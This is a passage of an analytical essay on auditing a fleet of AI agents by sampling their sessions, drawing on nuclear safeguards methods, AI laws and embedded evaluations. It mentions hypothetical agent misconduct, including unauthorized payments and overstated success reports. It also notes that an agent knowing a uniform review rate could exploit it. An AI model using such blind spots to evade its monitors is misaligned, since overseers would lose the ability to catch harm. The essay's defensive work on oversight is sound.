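Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators start from a company's claims about its own safety, verify or falsify them, and report the results publicly. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies this to monitoring and proposes six claims to test. One is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses AI internally. Others are that the monitors can be trusted and that they would detect a "rogue internal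 deployment", meaning agents running inside the company without its authorization.

An auditor cannot prove that coverage is complete by finding monitored agents, however many, because a single unmonitored one would disprove the claim. A company could make the claim easier to test by including a number, for example that monitored sessions account for at least 99.9 percent of the tokens on the provider's bill. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a first trial, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of their work.

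Evaluators disagree about how much of the evidence must be public. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that an independent evaluator can inspect a company's secrets and report only a conclusion, and points out that financial auditors routinely see confidential information. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. A sampling audit avoids part of this problem because the auditor can publish the number of sessions listed, reviewed and missing, and the number of violations found, without releasing a transcript.

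### What the law requires

None of the main laws on advanced AI appears to set a sampling rate or a detection probability for reviews of agents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

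Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Its main clauses on outside review, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, require large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and to hire an independent auditor to check that they comply with the law. The quoted clauses do not specify how many records the auditor has to examine. If a developer wrote a detection probability into its own framework, the auditor would presumably have a number to check.

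The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It also requires automatic logs for systems it classifies as high-risk, and companies must keep these logs for at least six months. Charnock and colleagues quote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models as calling for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", again without a sampling rate. The three state laws apply to companies that develop frontier models, so they would not cover a company that only rents a model to run 5,000 agents.

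#### Should there be a legal minimum?

The main argument for a legal minimum is that reviews are expensive and customers can't see them. In the invented fleet, a company that aimed for a 50 percent detection probability would need only a third as many reviews as one that aimed for 95 percent, and could charge lower prices. A legal minimum would remove this advantage and make it harder for a company to cut its reviews after a year without violations. The federal rules for nuclear inventories at Los Alamos, which specify 95 percent confidence, are a precedent.

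Cotra thinks people are talking about verifying and auditing AI companies before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Her argument is about the risk of losing control of AI, so it applies less to a simple count of reviewed sessions. But legislators would still have to decide what the reviews should be able to find, and harm from agents can't be measured in physical units.

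A rule to review a flat percentage of sessions would be easy to write into law but would protect the strata very unevenly. If a company reviewed a random 5 percent of all sessions, perfect reviewers would have a 99.4 percent chance of finding at least one of 100 violations in stratum A, but only a 5 percent chance of finding a single violation in stratum C.

A required detection probability would avoid this, but a company could weaken it by choosing a high goal quantity. If the invented company raised its goal from 100 to 1,000 harm units, it could claim the same 95 percent detection probability with 2,014 weekly reviews instead of 12,597. The law would also have to regulate the goal quantity and require tests of the reviewers' sensitivity. Either kind of minimum would make each listed session more expensive, giving companies a reason to leave agents off the list.

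For now, the case for mandatory disclosure is stronger. A law could require companies to compare their lists of agents with bills and credential records, and to publish their coverage, sample sizes, goal quantities and measured sensitivity. Regulators could later use those figures to set a minimum, starting with agents that can do serious harm in a single session. Until they do, a company could legally publish and follow a weak plan.

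## What would a full plan look like for a company with 5,000 agents?

No law yet specifies what the invented company's reviews must be able to find, so the company has to choose its own goal quantity and detection probability, then fit the reviews to its budget. Nuclear inspectors have worked through the same steps. In *Independent Verification of a Material Balance at a LEU Fuel Fabrication Plant* (1977), Sorenson, McSweeney and colleagues planned an inspection of a model factory for low-enriched uranium fuel. They grouped the factory's items by the amount of material in each, calculated sample sizes for eight goal quantities between 300 and 10,000 kg of uranium, and estimated what the checks would cost.

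Sorenson and colleagues describe any goal quantity as "somewhat arbitrary", but they show that it can be too ambitious. One version of their plan aimed for a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 1,000 kg, but would have achieved only about 24 percent because the systematic measurement errors were too large. The chance of detecting a loss of 6,500 kg would have been 94 percent.

The invented company's plan has eight parts:

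| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Goal quantity | 100 harm units a week |
| Strata | A: read-only access. B: can change code or documents. C: can move money or holds administrator rights |
| Review rates | 5,000 sessions a week, divided so that the goal quantity is equally hard to hide in any stratum |
| Alarm threshold | 5 percent false alarms, with an assumed sensitivity of 0.8 |
| Random share | All 5,000 reviews. Sessions flagged by automated screening are extra |
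| Running charts | One token chart for each agent, one for each stratum and one for the fleet |
| Response to alarms | A person investigates every alarm and looks for the cause of every confirmed violation |
| Model changes | The count of clean reviews starts again for each new version |

### What 5,000 reviews can detect

Perfect reviewers would have to read 12,597 sessions a week for a 95 percent chance of detecting 100 units of harm. The company can afford 5,000. To find the best detection probability within this budget, it can try different values of β in the IAEA's rule until the sample sizes for the three strata add up to 5,000. This happens at a β of about 0.43:

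| Stratum | Sessions a week | Reviews | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70,000 | 592 | 0.8% |
| B | 26,000 | 2,118 | 8.1% |
| C | 4,000 | 2,290 | 57% |

If violations do exactly 100 units of harm in a week, perfect reviewers have a 57 percent chance of finding at least one, whichever strata the violations are in.

Sorenson and colleagues suggest several ways to shrink a plan that is too expensive, including accepting a lower detection probability and raising the goal quantity. They consider these two much the same. The company's 5,000 reviews have a 95 percent chance of detecting 353 units of harm, so it could advertise either "57 percent" or "95 percent" for the same reviews. Anyone comparing two companies' detection probabilities therefore needs to know each company's goal quantity.

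Sorenson and colleagues also suggest giving less protection against unlikely kinds of theft. The company could read all 4,000 sessions in stratum C and divide the other 1,000 reviews between A and B. Perfect reviewers would certainly find any violation in C, but the chance of detecting 100 units of harm in A or B would fall to 26 percent. This might suit a company that considers an unauthorized payment far worse than anything its other agents could do.

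#### Repeated violations and single ones

If violations do 100 units of harm every week, each new sample gives reviewers another chance to catch one. Perfect reviewers have an 82 percent chance of finding at least one violation within two weeks and a 97 percent chance within four. By the end of the fourth week, the violations may have done 400 units of harm.

If an agent in stratum C makes one unauthorized payment and then behaves well, even perfect reviewers have a 43 percent chance of missing it that week, and samples from later weeks won't include it. The company could read the rest of that week's sessions later, but this would leave fewer reviews for newer sessions and wouldn't recover the money. To prevent a single severe violation like this, the company needs to require approval before an agent makes a payment.

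### Mistakes by reviewers

The company's reviewers are AI models that miss some violations. At a sensitivity of 0.8, the same 5,000 reviews have a 49 percent chance of detecting 100 units of harm in A or B, but only a 46 percent chance of detecting a single violation in C. Moving about 100 reviews to C makes the chance 48 percent in each group, with 567 sessions read in A, 2,044 in B and 2,389 in C. If the harm recurs every week, the chance of detecting it within four weeks is 93 percent.

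The four-week figure holds only if the reviewers' misses are unrelated. If there is a 20 percent chance that the reviewers would never recognize this kind of violation, the figure falls to about 77 percent.

The plan keeps all 5,000 random reviews and pays for automated screening separately. Moving half of the reviews to sessions flagged by screening would probably find more violations, but the weekly probability of detecting violations that screening can't recognize would fall from 48 to 26 percent.

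### What the plan costs

At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, 5,000 reviews a week produce about 250 false alarms. If each takes an hour to resolve, the company needs six or seven people working 40 hours a week. At an assumed $100 per hour, this work costs $25,000 a week.

The price of an AI review depends mainly on how much the model reads. In the workplace test by Zhang and colleagues, a full audit of one run used an average of 24,800 new input tokens, 21,100 tokens that the model had recently read and could reuse at a lower price, and 1,870 output tokens. At assumed prices of $3, $0.30 and $15 per million tokens, the audit would cost about 11 cents. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in cost about $300 per transcript.

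This plan assumes that each review involves reading a million tokens once, which costs $3. Reading 5,000 sessions a week then costs $15,000, and false alarms bring the weekly total to $40,000, or $8 per review. At that rate, reviewing all 100,000 sessions would cost $800,000 a week.

False alarms therefore cost more than the reading does. The rules that Zhang and colleagues used to select actions for audit would save about seven cents in tokens per run at these prices. They also halved the false alarm rate in the test, from 11.8 to 5.9 percent, which would save $5.90 per harmless run. The test included only 68 harmless runs, so the second saving is uncertain, but it would have to be almost a hundred times smaller to match the saving in tokens.

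In the nuclear example, too, one kind of check accounted for most of the cost. Sorenson and colleagues assumed that a simple check cost $4 and a chemical analysis $200. One of their plans called for 2,895 simple checks, costing less than $12,000, and about 590 analyses, costing $118,000. They expected real prices to differ from their assumptions by a factor of two or three, and recommended that inspectors record their own costs and times for use in later plans. The company can start recording its own from the first week.

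### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the weekly budget at $40,000. The baseline detection probability is 48 percent. If reviews or alarms become cheaper, the company can afford more reviews. In each case, it reallocates its reviews to protect the strata equally.

| Assumption | Better case | Detection | Worse case | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
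| Harm per violation in every stratum | Half | 73% | Double | 34% |
| False alarm rate, now 5% | 2.5% | 64% | 10% | 31% |
| Sensitivity, now 0.8 | 1.0 | 57% | 0.4 | 26% |
| Price of reading a session, now $3 | $1.50 | 57% | $6 | 36% |
| Harm per violation in C only, now 100 units | 50 | 56% | 200 | 48% |

The harm weights make the largest difference, with 39 percentage points between the two cases. They also have the least evidence behind them. Halving all the weights has the same effect as doubling the goal quantity.

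Halving reviewers' sensitivity lowers the detection probability the most from its starting value. The company could measure sensitivity by planting 100 known violations among the sessions, and the reviews would cost about $300. If reviewers recognized 80 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for their sensitivity would run from about 71 to 87 percent. The detection probability would then be between 43 and 51 percent, if real violations were as easy to recognize as the planted ones.

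The price of a review matters more than it appears to in the table, which changes each assumption by a factor of two or less. The estimates of that price, 11 cents and $300, differ by a factor of more than 2,000. At 11 cents, the same budget would give a detection probability of 68 percent. At $300, the company could afford only 131 reviews a week, and its detection probability would be below 2 percent even if every review were perfect. The company has to find out how deeply a reviewer needs to read before it can rely on any of these figures.

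#### Changing two assumptions together

*Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria* (Mullen and Reardon, 1981) is a similar study of plants that make low-enriched uranium fuel. It varied seven assumptions across 62 cases, often several at once, because the effect of one can depend on the level of another. The accuracy of the inspector's measurements, the goal quantity and the amount of uranium passing through the plant affected detection most. Inspectors seldom reached their target detection probability, and changing the target made little difference to the probability they achieved.

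The false alarm rate had only a minor effect in Mullen and Reardon's study. It matters much more in the agent fleet because false alarms use up over half of the budget. Mullen and Reardon assumed that an alarm would start an investigation but did not examine in detail what the investigators would do.

Some assumptions change together, such as sensitivity and the false alarm rate, which both depend on the alarm threshold. Suppose the company raises the threshold until only 2 percent of innocent sessions set off an alarm. If suspicion scores follow bell curves, sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.67. But each review now costs $5 instead of $8, so the company can afford 8,000 reviews, and the detection probability rises from 48 to 60 percent. False alarms also fall from 250 to 160 a week.

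A rate of 1 percent would be too strict for stratum C because sensitivity would fall to 0.56. Even if the company read every session there once, it would have only a 56 percent chance of finding a lone violation. The best threshold for the rest of the fleet depends on how real scores are distributed, so the company should start at 5 percent and raise the threshold only after testing it on sessions with known answers.

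### Compared with reviewing 5 percent of everything

A company without a safeguards plan might simply review a random 5 percent of sessions in every stratum. This also takes 5,000 reviews and costs $40,000 a week, but 3,500 of the reviews go to stratum A, 1,300 to B and only 200 to C. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the two approaches have these chances of detecting 100 units of harm:

| Violations in a week | Uniform 5% | Safeguards plan |
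|---|---|---|
| 100 in A | 98% | 48% |
| 50 in A and 5 in B | 89% | 48% |
| 10 in B | 34% | 48% |
| 1 in C | 4% | 48% |

The uniform rate is much better at detecting widespread minor violations, but it is very unlikely to catch a lone severe one, and an agent or attacker who knew the rate could exploit that. A company with a uniform rate would need nearly 60,000 reviews a week to have a 48 percent chance of finding a single violation in C.

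The safeguards plan finds about as many violations on average as the uniform rate, but they are more harmful. If one session in 1,000 were a violation in every stratum, reviewers would find about four a week with either approach. Those found under the safeguards plan would account for 208 units of harm, compared with 29 under the uniform rate.

This advantage depends on the harm weights. If a violation did the same harm in every stratum, the IAEA's rule would produce a uniform rate. A company that doubts its weights could reserve some reviews for a uniform sample of the whole fleet, though this would lower the detection probability in C.

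### After an alarm

For Sorenson and colleagues, one gross defect is enough to reject the whole group of items and investigate the cause. The invented company has good reason to take a single confirmed violation just as seriously.

Each violation that reviewers find in stratum A represents about 154 in that stratum, because they read so few of its sessions. Each one found in B represents about 16, and each in C about two. A single violation therefore puts the estimated harm between 154 and 209 units, above the goal quantity whichever stratum it comes from. An estimate from one violation is very rough, but it justifies reading linked sessions, looking for others where the same condition arose, and pausing the copies exposed to that condition if the danger continues.

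This response would be excessive for common misconduct. If the company counted every overstated success as a violation, and 2 percent of sessions in stratum A contained one, reviewers would confirm about nine a week there alone. A chart of the weekly rate is more useful for such behavior.

The token charts produce about five more false alarms a week, which adds roughly $500 to the cost.

The company also needs a rule for disclosing what it finds. OpenAI published its framework for reporting misalignment along with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Deciding in advance what to disclose makes it harder to keep quiet about an embarrassing case.

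### After a model change

Suppose a tenth of the agents in stratum A receive a new version of their model. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the company needs about 2,620 reviews that find no violation, or 655 a week for four weeks, to be 95 percent confident that the new version meets the limit of one violation in 700 sessions. During those weeks, the weekly detection probability for the rest of the fleet falls from 48 to about 43 percent.

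An update in C is much harder to clear. The limit there is one violation in 4,000 sessions, and showing that the new version met it would take about 15,000 clean reviews. Even if all 200 agents were already using the update, reviewers would have to read every session in the stratum for almost four weeks. The company should therefore keep approvals and spending limits in place for the new version, even if its first samples show no violations.

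### What the company can say after a month without findings

A company that finds no misconduct cannot conclude from this that its agents are safe, because its checks may have missed some. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI reported that the monitor for its internal agents raised no alerts of the highest severity and about 1,000 of moderate severity over five months and tens of millions of agent runs. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed misconduct in real use.

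The invented company's report, like the claims that monika_j and Hobbhahn propose, has to keep coverage, detection and trust separate, because a clean result is worth little if any of them fails. Similarly, Sorenson and colleagues point out that if inspectors at a nuclear plant leave out shipments, they have no chance of detecting a falsification there and cannot draw a conclusion about the whole plant.

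After four weeks at the original 5 percent threshold, the company could truthfully publish something like this:

In the past four weeks, the company's agents completed 400,000 listed sessions. It selected 20,000 at random for review: 2,268 of 280,000 in stratum A, 8,176 of 104,000 in B and 9,556 of 16,000 in C. Investigators examined about 1,000 alarms and confirmed no violations. Reviewers recognized 80 percent of the violations planted to test them. If they recognize real violations equally often, the company can be 95 percent confident that violations in listed sessions did less than about 460 units of harm in total. A single violation in C would have had a 52 percent chance of going undetected. These figures do not cover unlisted sessions or kinds of misconduct that the reviewers cannot recognize.

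A reader would also need the harm weights, because the limit of 460 units could mean up to 460 violations in A, 46 in B or four in C. The IAEA manual likewise lists calculating a confidence interval for the number of defects as one of the steps of an inspection.

The company can't treat its 20,000 reviews as a simple random sample, because sessions did not all have the same chance of review. Nearly half of the reviews were in C, which has only 4 percent of the sessions, and those reviews provide little information about the 280,000 sessions in A. Ignoring the strata would make the result look much better. If no violations were found, the rule of three, which assumes an equal chance of review, would suggest a violation rate below 0.015 percent, or at most 60 violations among 400,000 sessions.

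Even after a clean month, the company could not be 95 percent confident that it had met its goal, because the limit of 460 units averages 115 a week, slightly above the goal of 100. A fifth clean week would lower the average to 92.
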